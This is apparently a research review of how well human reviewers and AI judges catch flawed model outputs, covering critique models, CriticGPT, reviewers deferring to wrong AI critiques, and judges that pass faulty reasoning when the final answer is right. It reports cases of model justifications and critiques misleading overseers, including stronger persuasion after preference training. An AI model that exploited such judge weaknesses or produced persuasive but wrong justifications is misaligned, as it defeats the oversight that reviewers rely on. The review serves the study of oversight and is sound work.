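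Nobody seems to have followed reviewers for weeks or months to see whether requiring reasons keeps helping them catch errors. The closest thing to a longer field study that Tao and colleagues found was Alshehri and colleagues' (2026) study of a writing course. Students logged their prompts, the AI output they consulted, what they accepted or rejected, and why. Their writing became more fluent, and they reported thinking more critically about digital material. But the logs were only one part of the course, and the researchers didn't measure how students responded to individual good and bad suggestions.

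People might write less boilerplate when justifying a decision if the next step depends on what they write. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built ExtendAI, an AI system that responds to the user's own rationale for a decision instead of recommending one. In an investment task, it fitted into people's decision-making better than a system that made recommendations, but this doesn't show that people would catch more errors.

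An organisation could also ask for reasons on a random sample of outputs, which would take less work and might stay effective for longer. It would need to check that reviewers didn't become less careful with the rest. The most direct way to test whether any such rule still works would be to plant a few flawed outputs every week among outputs known to be sound, and track both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Response times would also help. In the trial, students who wrote reasons but accepted everything took less than half as long as the others who wrote reasons, so a reviewer whose comments start arriving twice as fast may have stopped reading.

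## Do human reviewers find more flaws when a model writes the critique?

In Tao and colleagues' trial, many of the students who rejected flawed suggestions never named the flaw. A model can list possible flaws, so that reviewers only have to check them. With this help, people have found more flaws in summaries and code, but they have also repeated the model's false objections and paid less attention to whatever it didn't mention. The main studies are only indirect evidence on whether requiring people to articulate their reasoning helps, because the people without a model's help also wrote critiques.

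### Checking a flaw instead of finding it

Suppose a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. A reviewer has to redo the sum to find the mistake. But if a critique points out that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, the reviewer can go straight to that column, where 5 plus 9 makes 14. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used sums like this one as a test. In its critique task, a model receives a question and an answer and has to point out a specific flaw in the answer.

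The same applies to the meiosis page. A reviewer who reads that cells copy their DNA in the S phase, not in prophase I, can check this in a minute. But a critique of a specialised argument may make a claim that only a specialist can assess. And confirming one flaw doesn't show whether the rest of the page is correct.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on human-written critiques, mostly of summaries that covered one aspect of a text. One question asked for the setting of a story about a quiet king called Steve. The summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it was a video game.

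They then tested whether such critiques help people find flaws. Labellers, the workers who evaluate a model's answers, had to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could think of. Some worked alone. Others saw up to eight model critiques and could adopt any of them with a click, then edit the text. A third of the summaries came from the model, a third from people doing their best, and a third from people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw.

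Labellers with model critiques found about 50% more flaws overall, and took only slightly longer.

| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries that labellers criticised | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of those criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

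The paper's introduction says that labellers found the deliberate flaws 50% more often, but a rise from 27% to 45% is a 67% increase. The 27% and 45% each have a standard error of about five percentage points, so the true gain could be between about 4 and 32 points.

The results on deliberate flaws are the best evidence here, because labellers had to name the flaw and couldn't succeed just by being more suspicious, although a longer list of objections is more likely to include it. The rise from 54% to 78% is harder to interpret because nobody had established which of the model's summaries were sound, so some of the additional criticism could be false alarms.

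Labellers with help from a model made more criticisms in total, but the share that were valid hardly changed. The recipient of a review therefore also has more invalid criticisms to deal with, about 0.39 per misleading summary, up from 0.23.

The task also wasn't very hard. Labellers needed at most about ten minutes and were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. Some of the flaws they missed on their own may have been in passages they skipped. A model that reads everything has an advantage there, but it might help less with an argument that the reviewer has read in full and still doesn't understand.

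### When a model can tell that an answer is bad but not why

A model might correctly give the summary of the King Steve story a 90% chance of containing a flaw, yet write a critique that mentions only style and doesn't help a reviewer. Saunders and colleagues measured how often something like this happens by comparing models' abilities to generate answers, discriminate good answers from bad ones, and critique answers. They call the differences generator–discriminator–critique gaps.

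To measure the gaps, they had a model write two answers to the same question and then chose between them in different ways:

- **Generator:** take either answer, without choosing.
- **Discriminator:** take the answer that the model scores as less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique:** have the model criticise both answers and a person judge how valid and serious the criticisms are, then take the answer that comes off better.

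If choosing answers by the discriminator's scores gives better results than choosing them by the critiques, the scores must reflect something that the critiques leave out. The discriminator did better on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap between the two didn't shrink as the models became more capable.

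A model that marks an answer down without naming a flaw may not have noticed one. Saunders and colleagues point out that it could instead be recognising the writing style of a careless labeller. Critics can also name flaws that a discriminator misses. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) examined the tenth of cases in which its largest discriminator was most confidently wrong about a piece of code. The critics still named the planted bug in about 54% of these cases.

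Later models can also be similar in one ability and differ in the other. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions to science questions from sound ones, but worse at identifying the error. An organisation that shows its reviewers only the critiques could therefore be discarding useful information in the model's scores. It could instead send an answer to a specialist when the model scores it badly but can't give a convincing reason.

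### Bugs planted in code

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied code instead of summaries. They paid contractors to add subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder for people and models to find.

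The researchers used these programs to train a critic called CriticGPT. Contractors who knew which bug a program contained compared and rated several critiques of it. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings, then trained CriticGPT further to write critiques that the second model rated highly. When CriticGPT reviewed a program, a search procedure produced 28 candidate critiques and picked one based on its predicted rating plus a bonus for each problem it raised.

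For comparison, contractors reviewed programs without a critic. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular libraries or the bugs were very hard to spot.

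In a further condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could keep, delete, edit or add comments.

| Who wrote the critique | How many real problems it covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Many more | Most |
| Contractor starting from CriticGPT's critique | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

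Contractors working with CriticGPT found no more flaws than the model did by itself. They helped mainly by removing bad comments, often deleting CriticGPT's but less often adding their own.

Critics that raise more problems catch more real bugs but also raise more false ones. In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside a directory called "/safedir", but it only checked that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flagged that a directory with a similar name would get through. It also objected that the function could open files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else. Raising the bonus for each problem makes CriticGPT's reviews longer, with more valid and more unwarranted comments. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between the two is best.

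CriticGPT also critiqued ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Other contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave a substantially lower rating to only 6% of them. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

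The most discouraging result, reported in the paper's appendix, is that critiques didn't significantly help contractors choose between two solutions to a difficult programming problem. One of the solutions passed all the tests, and contractors had 20 minutes to pick it without running any code. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, then sampled a single critique of each, and the critic often couldn't find the bug either. This experiment is the closest either OpenAI study comes to measuring the accuracy of reviewers' verdicts, but it used an early version of the critic. Longer lists of real problems may be useful in themselves, but they don't guarantee better verdicts.

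### Everyone was writing critiques

In both studies, the people working without a model's help also wrote critiques. Saunders and colleagues had them list every flaw they could find, and McAleese and colleagues had them write code reviews. The studies therefore measure how much a model's critique adds to a person's own. Neither compares writing a critique with giving only a verdict, so neither can show whether requiring overseers to articulate their reasoning helps.

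Labellers who wrote critiques by themselves still missed 73% of the deliberate flaws, so writing a critique isn't enough to make reviewers reliable. The labellers might have missed even more if they had only approved or rejected the summaries, but nobody tested this.

People who had a model's help may also have articulated less than people who didn't. In Saunders and colleagues' study, most of the criticisms that assisted labellers submitted came from the model, and the labellers edited only 15% of those they adopted. Clicking "use" on a finished critique takes much less thought than composing one. If composing critiques helps people notice errors, the assisted labellers lost some of that benefit, and the model's critiques made up for the loss.

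An experiment could separate these effects with four groups. Two would give only verdicts and two would write critiques, and in each pair one group would see a model's critique. Writing might well help people who work alone but add little for those who already have a good list of likely problems from the model.

### How much critics have improved

Critics have improved a great deal since 2022, as their results against human-written critiques show.

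| Critic | What it reviewed | Compared with critiques written by people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's critique model, 2022 | Summaries | Substantially less often helpful |
| CriticGPT, 2024 | Code with naturally occurring bugs | Preferred 63% of the time, but with more invented bugs |
| GPT-5.2 with research tools, 2026 | Scientific papers | More often correct, important and well supported all at once (60% against 48%), but less often correct (86% against 92%) |

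The rows can't be compared directly because the tasks and reviewers differ. The contractors in 2024 were ordinary paid reviewers, while those in the last row were the top-rated human reviewers of each paper.

That last result comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The ratings did not rely on whether a reviewer's overall recommendation was right. All three models tested made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but the models' correct criticisms were more often significant.

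The models could make only five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine. Kim and colleagues consider this a stricter test for the models, but it could also have made them look better, since a reviewer limited to five criticisms can leave out the weaker ones. Criticisms are also hard to judge. Two scientists who rated the same ones agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most criticisms were correct.

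About a quarter of the models' criticisms didn't appear in any human review, and 82% of those were correct. But two models made the same criticism about six times as often as two people did, so an organisation that uses three models shouldn't treat them as three independent reviewers.

*FindTheFlaws* gives a better idea of how often critics miss subtle errors. For its science questions, Recchia and colleagues started with flawed solutions that a model had drafted. Experts, most of them with PhDs, rewrote many of these so that a non-expert could fall for them even with time to search the internet. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, did best and identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. In medicine, o3 identified the problem in 80% of flawed answers, while a single clinician identified it in 34%.

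Newer models probably do better. But *FindTheFlaws* tests how well models and experts detect errors on their own, not how well people detect them with the help of a critique. A critic that finds 80% of errors helps only if the reviewer accepts its correct objections and rejects its false ones.

### When the model is wrong

*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) argues that in peer review, as critics produce more objections, deciding which are justified becomes the harder job. This applies equally to overseers. A reviewer who accepts a false objection rejects a sound output, and a reviewer may stop looking for flaws after reading a critique that lists none.

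Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, tested this with people who checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web, quoted relevant sources, reasoned about each claim and judged the sentence, and different groups saw different parts of this work.

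The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant was right about 60% of them, while people without help were right about 69%. Seeing the search results and quotations raised people's accuracy to 73%. Adding the assistant's reasoning and judgements removed most of that gain, because they helped people a lot when the assistant was right but made them less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

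| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgements | 86% | Significantly lower than with nothing |

This is the clearest evidence that a wrong critique can mislead reviewers, although it combines cases where the assistant called an accurate sentence inaccurate with cases where it called an inaccurate sentence accurate. Only the former are false objections. For both, the practical lesson is probably that a critic should show the passage or source that supports its objection, and perhaps leave the conclusion to the reviewer.

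In a later round, the raters had more practice and were more accurate without help. Even the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and a display that included the assistant's judgements and confidence made raters less accurate overall. A trial with beginners could therefore exaggerate how much experienced reviewers would gain from the help.

Showing people a model's arguments for both answers has had mixed results. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could then change their answers after questioning a model that was right about three of the four. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. Across both groups, people were right 71% of the time, below the 75%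 they would have scored by always following the model. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

An invented bug is especially hard to notice in a program that has a real one, because the critic is right that the code is faulty but wrong about why. *FindTheFlaws* includes arguments about code that reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning. The best model identified what was wrong with them only 40% of the time, and individual human experts did so 26% of the time. The experts often disagreed, so the scoring may partly explain the low rates. Still, a programmer who accepts such a critique may change code that worked and leave the real bug in place.

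Organisations can also check critiques before reviewers see them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a large AI conference in which a second model checked the AI-written reviews for problems and the organisers read the ones it flagged. This adds work, and the second model may miss the same problems as the first.

### Should reviewers write their findings first?

A model's critique can influence where people look as well as what they believe. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 problems in small programs and analysed reviews by 29 developers. The developers wrote some reviews alone and started others from a review by GPT-4.

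| | Working alone | Starting from GPT-4's review |
|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% |
| Problems reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Different lines of code commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers added few of their own. If they had kept all of the model's findings and searched the rest of the code as well as they did alone, the combined reviews would have contained about 71%, assuming people and the model miss problems independently. That figure is too high because some problems are hard for everyone, but starting from the model's list clearly led the developers to miss problems they would otherwise have found. They mostly commented on lines mentioned in that list, and the additional problems they reported were mostly minor.

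In a third condition, the developers received a review that listed every planted problem, and believed that an AI system had written it. They kept nearly all of the comments but saved no time, since they still had to understand and check them.

Peer review raises similar concerns. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that in a small feasibility study, a detailed AI critique seemed to influence which issues human supervisors paid attention to. If so, reviewers can pick up the critic's habits. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that recent models, unlike earlier ones, take most of their criticisms from a paper's appendix. Human reviews now also include more criticism of appendices, although the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused this.

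Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments. They didn't test this, but it is sensible because a critique the reviewer hasn't seen can't affect their search, and the organisation can compare the two lists to find out what each contributed.

Peer reviewers at ICLR, a large AI conference, drafted their reviews before a model commented on them. The model pointed out vague remarks and misunderstandings of the paper. In a randomised study, this feedback led reviewers to revise their reports and engage more with the authors' replies. This shows that reviewers will respond to a model after drafting a review, but not that they find more flaws.

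Writing an answer first won't stop people from deferring to the model. Everyone in the first *Confirmation bias* study recorded an answer before consulting the model, and the probability they gave to the model's answer still rose from 53% to 81% on average. They had good reason to defer, since their first answers were barely better than guesses. Because everyone answered first, the study can't show whether answering first made them defer less.

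Reviewers may accept a model's critique more readily after listing findings than after giving a single verdict, because they can add a third bug to a list of two without giving up either, whereas accepting the model's "B" means abandoning their own "A". The model's critique should therefore appear after every review, including when the reviewer and the model both approve the output. Otherwise nothing prompts a second look at the mistakes they share, as happened in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment.

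## Do models detect errors better when they reason in writing first?

A model can also judge answers without a human reviewer, and developers can easily tell it to write out its reasoning before it decides. Judges that do this are better at checking mathematics and code, but hardly any better on questions of factual recall. They still pass many solutions with faulty steps if the final answer is right, and some prompts that seem to make a judge more accurate mostly make it stricter.

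### Why the order of the words matters

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from all the text before it. If the first token has to be the verdict, the model must compute it in a single pass through its network. If the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning first, it gets 300 more passes, and each can use the tokens already written. In a long sum, for example, the model can write down each carried digit instead of having to produce the total at once.

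Suppose a judge is checking the page that says cells copy their DNA in prophase I. It is more likely to reject the page if it first writes that copying happens in the S phase, and more likely to approve it if it first writes that the page is clear and well organised. Reasons it writes after the verdict can't affect the verdict unless the prompt lets it change its answer. Many current models also reason in hidden text before they display anything, so asking only for a verdict doesn't guarantee that the model will answer without reasoning first.

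Researchers can run the same model on the same items with its reasoning switched on and off, which removes some of the problems of human trials, such as fatigue and the desire to impress a manager. But these comparisons can't separate the effect of articulation from the effect of extra computing time, because the model gets that time by writing more.

### Where reasoning first helps

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges, with and without reasoning. Each judge had to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Reasoning improved accuracy most on mathematics and code. On knowledge and safety questions the gains were small, and accuracy sometimes fell. Because the judge had to pick one answer, it couldn't have raised its score by objecting more readily, so the gains reflect a better ability to tell the stronger answer from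 the weaker one.

Zhang and colleagues then read through individual cases. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps or weigh several criteria. On factual recall, the judge usually reached the same verdict with or without reasoning, as expected, since a judge that doesn't know when a treaty was signed won't find out by writing about it. In the cases where reasoning hurt, the judge had brought in irrelevant considerations. Reasoning also helped less as the models got larger, because the larger ones did better without it. The largest had only 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the benefit for the best models could be smaller.

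A judge that contradicts itself is also unreliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. A consistent judge should prefer the same answer whichever comes first. In the easy set, the answers came from models of very different ability, and in the hard set they all came from the same model. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the hard cases.

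Judges that gave no explanation were less consistent on the easy comparisons, but the effects on the hard ones were mixed. Longer reasoning helped only slightly. These results are disappointing because overseers most need help with hard comparisons. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge could be perfectly consistent by always picking the longer answer, even when it is worse.

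Reasoning for longer made almost no difference to accuracy in one comparison from Vaugrante and Hagendorff's *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026). Ten models judging 600 answers to very difficult exam questions were right 96.5% of the time at their default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort. But the judges were given the correct answer to each question, so they only had to decide whether two answers matched.

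Vaugrante and Hagendorff's scoring also limited how much accuracy could differ between levels of reasoning effort. For 553 of the 600 items, at least 90% of the 60 judge set-ups agreed, and the majority verdict became the answer key. The researchers settled the other 47 items by hand. On those, changing the reasoning effort changed 13.5% of the verdicts without making them more accurate overall. A developer can probably save money by using low effort to match answers against a key, but the result is little evidence of how effort affects finding errors without one.

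### Where it makes models worse

Describing a face can make people worse at recognising it, and models may have a similar problem. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks on which deliberation or verbal thinking makes people worse, and compared models' direct answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning also made models worse on three of the tasks. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

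| Task | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a string of letters follows the same hidden rules as 15 examples | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Find a person among five similar faces | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learn the labels of ten vehicles when the obvious rule has exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |

Most of the other models showed the same pattern, though often with smaller losses. Seven of the eight models tested on the letter strings both with and without reasoning did worse with it, and the eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did slightly better. All six models tested on the faces did worse, although one model's drop could easily be chance. All three models that learned the vehicles needed more than twice as many rounds when they reasoned first.

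Liu and colleagues think reasoning hurts on the letter-string and face tasks because words capture the relevant details poorly. The vehicle task is a version of the "Dax" and "Kez" experiment, in which people who explained the categories learned them more slowly. The models were shown every earlier vehicle with its correct label, so they could have looked up each answer by the vehicle's colour. When GPT-4o reasoned first, it stopped improving at about eight right out of ten, the score it would get by following the general rule and ignoring the exceptions.

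Of these tasks, classifying letter strings is the closest to reviewing. Half of the strings were valid, and the other half had one letter changed, much like a document with a small planted flaw. Most models classified the strings less accurately when they reasoned first. Liu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the drop could come from missed flaws, false alarms or both.

The other three tasks didn't reproduce the human result, for different reasons. In the task most relevant to oversight, people become worse at recognising that two statements contradict each other when they first have to explain how both could be true. GPT-4o improved from 53% to 94% on one set of such statements when it reasoned first. Guessing would have given 50%, so its accuracy could hardly have fallen. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate model on that set without reasoning, fell from 73% to 68%. A judge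 that is already competent might therefore lose accuracy when it has to explain why a flawed output is acceptable.

Another task was to judge how much water a glass must hold to spill at the same angle as a second glass. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason about them. Reasoning made no significant difference to models, which have no experience of movement to draw on. In the remaining task, people choose a worse apartment after deliberating over 48 facts that they saw for a second each, probably because they can't keep them all in mind. Models still have all the facts in their text, so for most models reasoning helped or made little difference.

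All these models date from 2024, and developers have since trained models much more heavily to reason, so the percentages are probably out of date. The explanation for them still suggests taking care when a judge assesses an image or the tone of a letter. In such cases, as with human reviewers, it is sensible to collect both a direct verdict and a reasoned one, and to send the output to another reviewer if they disagree.

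### Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer

Writing out their reasoning first helps judges most in mathematics, but there a judge can also solve the problem itself and compare answers instead of checking the solution line by line. This shortcut catches wrong answers but misses bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a test on which the shortcut fails by taking correct solutions to school and competition problems and damaging the reasoning while keeping the right answer.

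| Flaw | How the researchers made it | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Removed information from the question, so that the solution relies on facts nobody gave | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps of the solution in random order | 259 |
| Missing step | Deleted a step that the argument needs | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Had a model write a solution that asserts the answer instead of deriving it | 256 |

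Nine models graded the resulting 1,001 solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as flagging a flaw. The researchers prompted them to analyse each solution step by step before scoring it and set their reasoning effort to high. Because all the judges reasoned in writing first, the study can't show whether they did better than they would have with direct verdicts, but it shows how much they missed despite reasoning.

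Sun and colleagues also tested 195 American adults, who each solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Pass a sound solution | 83.1% | 90.5% or more |
| Flag a solution with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Flag faulty reasoning with a right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

OpenAI's o1, from 2024, has the lowest score in the last row. GPT-5, from 2025, flagged 51.6% of the faulty solutions, and Claude Fable 5, from 2026, flagged 83.4%. Newer models clearly do better, but even Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to about one faulty solution in six. Most models caught circular reasoning, many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps. The models wrote more when grading these solutions than when solving the problems, so writing too little doesn't explain their failures.

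Sun and colleagues conclude that people outperform most of the models at this task. People caught more of the flaws than most models did, but they also wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions, compared with 3% to 10% for the models. Their d′ was about 1.6. GPT-5's was between 1.3 and 1.9, depending on its exact false alarm rate, so it may have been just as good at telling sound reasoning from faulty reasoning but less likely to flag solutions overall. By the same calculation, o1 was worse than people (at most 1.2) and Claude Fable 5 was better (at least 2.3). People also had an easier set of problems, all at grade-school level.

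Some of the low scores may reflect disagreement about whether a student may skip a step that any reader could fill in. Teachers differ on this, and people were also close to chance at detecting missing steps. The grading prompt listed "logical leaps" as an error, but its worked examples showed shuffled steps and missing premises, not a missing step.

### The matchbox cars

In one of the problems, Jeff has 60 toy cars and trucks, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. In a normal solution, t is the number of trucks and 2t is the number of cars, so 3t = 60 and t = 20.

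The circular solution never does this. It uses a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to treat the number of trucks as a constant that must be 20. The reasons given are that 20 trucks and twice as many cars complete the set of 60, and that any other number would make this a different collection.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks. It treated the sentence about doubling as equivalent to t + 2t = 60, solved that equation itself and got 20. It then credited the student with sufficient and correct mathematical reasoning, although the student had written no equation. It mentioned the invented principles but dismissed them as unnecessary terminology that didn't justify a lower grade.

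Sun and colleagues call this forced rationalisation, in which the judge comments on something odd and then makes up a justification for it. A more charitable reading is that the solution contains a check of the answer, though no derivation, since it states the condition the answer has to meet, and 20 trucks and 40 cars do make 60. A generous teacher might give it some credit, but hardly full marks under a guide that penalises logical leaps.

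Self-explanation also involves filling in what a text leaves out, so a judge can repair a bad argument and then grade the repaired version. This risk may well grow with ability, since a more capable judge can repair more arguments. Claude Fable 5's score suggests that training can overcome this risk.

### Does the right answer hide the flaw?

Sun and colleagues argue that judges pass faulty solutions because the answer is right. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the judges' written reasoning. The judges often solved the problem themselves to confirm the answer, then overlooked the faulty step or made an excuse for it. They made far fewer excuses when the answer was wrong. This evidence is fairly weak, because the classifier agreed with human labels only 74% of the time and a judge's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its verdict.

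They therefore trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the internal activity of four open-weight models to predict whether the reasoning a model had just read was sound. In GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89% of the time on solutions that the model then judged correctly, but did worse than chance on faulty solutions that the model then accepted.

The researchers also used a probe to track these failures as the judge wrote. The probe's estimate of the chance that the model represented the solution as valid rose from about 50% at the start to above 80% just before the verdict. Reasoning in writing evidently didn't prevent these failures. But the researchers had selected these cases because the judge ended up passing the solutions, so the estimate would probably have risen anyway.

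An experiment by Sun and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They added one to the final answer and left the faulty reasoning unchanged. Depending on the model, 50.5% to 87.3% of the passes became rejections. They got similar results (52.2% to 85.6%) when they left the right answer in the text but replaced the model's internal activity at that point with the activity that a wrong answer produces. The judges' explanations also contained fewer excuses for faulty steps and more objections to them.

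This shows that the answer strongly affects the verdict. It is less clear that a right answer distorts how the judge assesses the steps, because a wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution regardless of its steps. The change in the explanations is better evidence of distortion, but it comes from the same imperfect classification method.

People are also more likely to say reasoning contains an error when they disagree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation, with a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. When the model's conclusion matched the accepted label, people flagged 31% of the arguments with a missing premise and 4% of the sound ones. When it didn't match, they flagged 48% and 27%, so false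 alarms rose more than correct detections.

### Telling the judge what to look for

In the same study, people caught contradictions (69%) and invented details (66%) much more often than missing premises (39%). Models also had the most trouble with missing premises. Unlike a contradiction, a missing premise isn't in the text, so a reader can only notice it by working out what should be there.

Asking the model again doesn't solve this. When Park and colleagues gave a model judge each argument five times, it identified missing premises in only 28% of its attempts and never found 58% of the missing premises. Changing the prompt helped much more. They tried three prompts on the same material, and the d′ and c values below are calculated from their results.

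| Prompt | Sound arguments flagged | Missing premises caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught | d′ for missing premises | c for missing premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Defines the three kinds of error | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Also tells the judge to check for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

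Defining the errors raised the catch rate for missing premises by 48 percentage points without adding false alarms, a very large gain in discrimination. Telling the judge to look specifically for missing premises raised the catch rate by another 11 points, but it also raised false alarms from 20% to 50% and made the judge worse at catching the other errors.

The extra instruction also made the judge worse at telling arguments with missing premises from sound ones. If the judge with the definitions had used a threshold low enough to flag half of the sound arguments, it would have caught about 95% of the missing premises instead of 90%. A developer who wants a stricter judge would do better to keep the definitions and lower the threshold.

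Definitions probably won't bring a gain of 48 points in ordinary use, because Park and colleagues planted exactly the three errors that the prompt defined. They point out that such a prompt depends on someone already suspecting the type of error. Human reviewers' checklists have the same limitation.

Feng and colleagues had judges write their own scoring guide for each question before comparing the answers. This reduced inconsistency between the two answer orders by 16.1% and contradictions across a whole set of comparisons by 11.0%. It helped more than having the judges reason for longer, probably because a judge without fixed criteria can apply a different standard to each pair.

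More detailed instructions can also make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt included detailed rules, more examples and a step-by-step procedure. Judges given this prompt were right about as often as those given the shortest one, but the share of their mistakes that consisted of accepting a wrong answer fell from 81% to 52%, meaning they missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms.

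### When the answer brings its own reasoning

A model judge often reads both its own reasoning and the reasoning that comes with the answer it is judging. The answer's reasoning can help the judge find a mistake, but it can also persuade the judge that a wrong answer is right.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of seeing an answer's justification from the effect of reasoning before judging it. Three small models judged 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, with or without the justification and with or without a short space for their own reasoning.

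| What the judge saw | Direct verdict | Own reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 55.0% correct | 85.0% correct |
| Answer and its justification | 84.8% correct | 90.8% correct |

The rise from 55% to 85% is less impressive than it looks because Zhu and colleagues chose the 40 answers so that direct verdicts on the answer alone would be wrong about half the time. They did this to get a balanced mixture of easy and hard cases, but it meant that almost any other method would have looked good beside direct verdicts. In the lower row, which is a fairer comparison, judges that could already see the justification gained six points by writing their own reasoning, or about seven more correct verdicts out of 120.

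The justifications didn't help people. Nineteen students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the justification. Justifications may also become more misleading as developers train models to give answers that people prefer. Zhu and colleagues looked at grade-school problems where judges had accepted a wrong answer without seeing a justification. When judges saw the justification, they caught 72% of the wrong answers from an early version of one model, but only 60% of those from the version after preference training.

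*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested a wider range of judges. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Each judge then gave a direct verdict on every answer, once without seeing Qwen's reasoning and once with it. The rates below are calculated from the paper's reported shares.

| Judge | Answer's reasoning | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
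|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Hidden | 50% | 16% | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Shown | 14% | 4% | 0.65 | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Hidden | 55% | 9% | 1.49 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Shown | 77% | 25% | 1.40 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hidden | 71% | 9% | 1.88 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shown | 92% | 44% | 1.59 | −0.64 |

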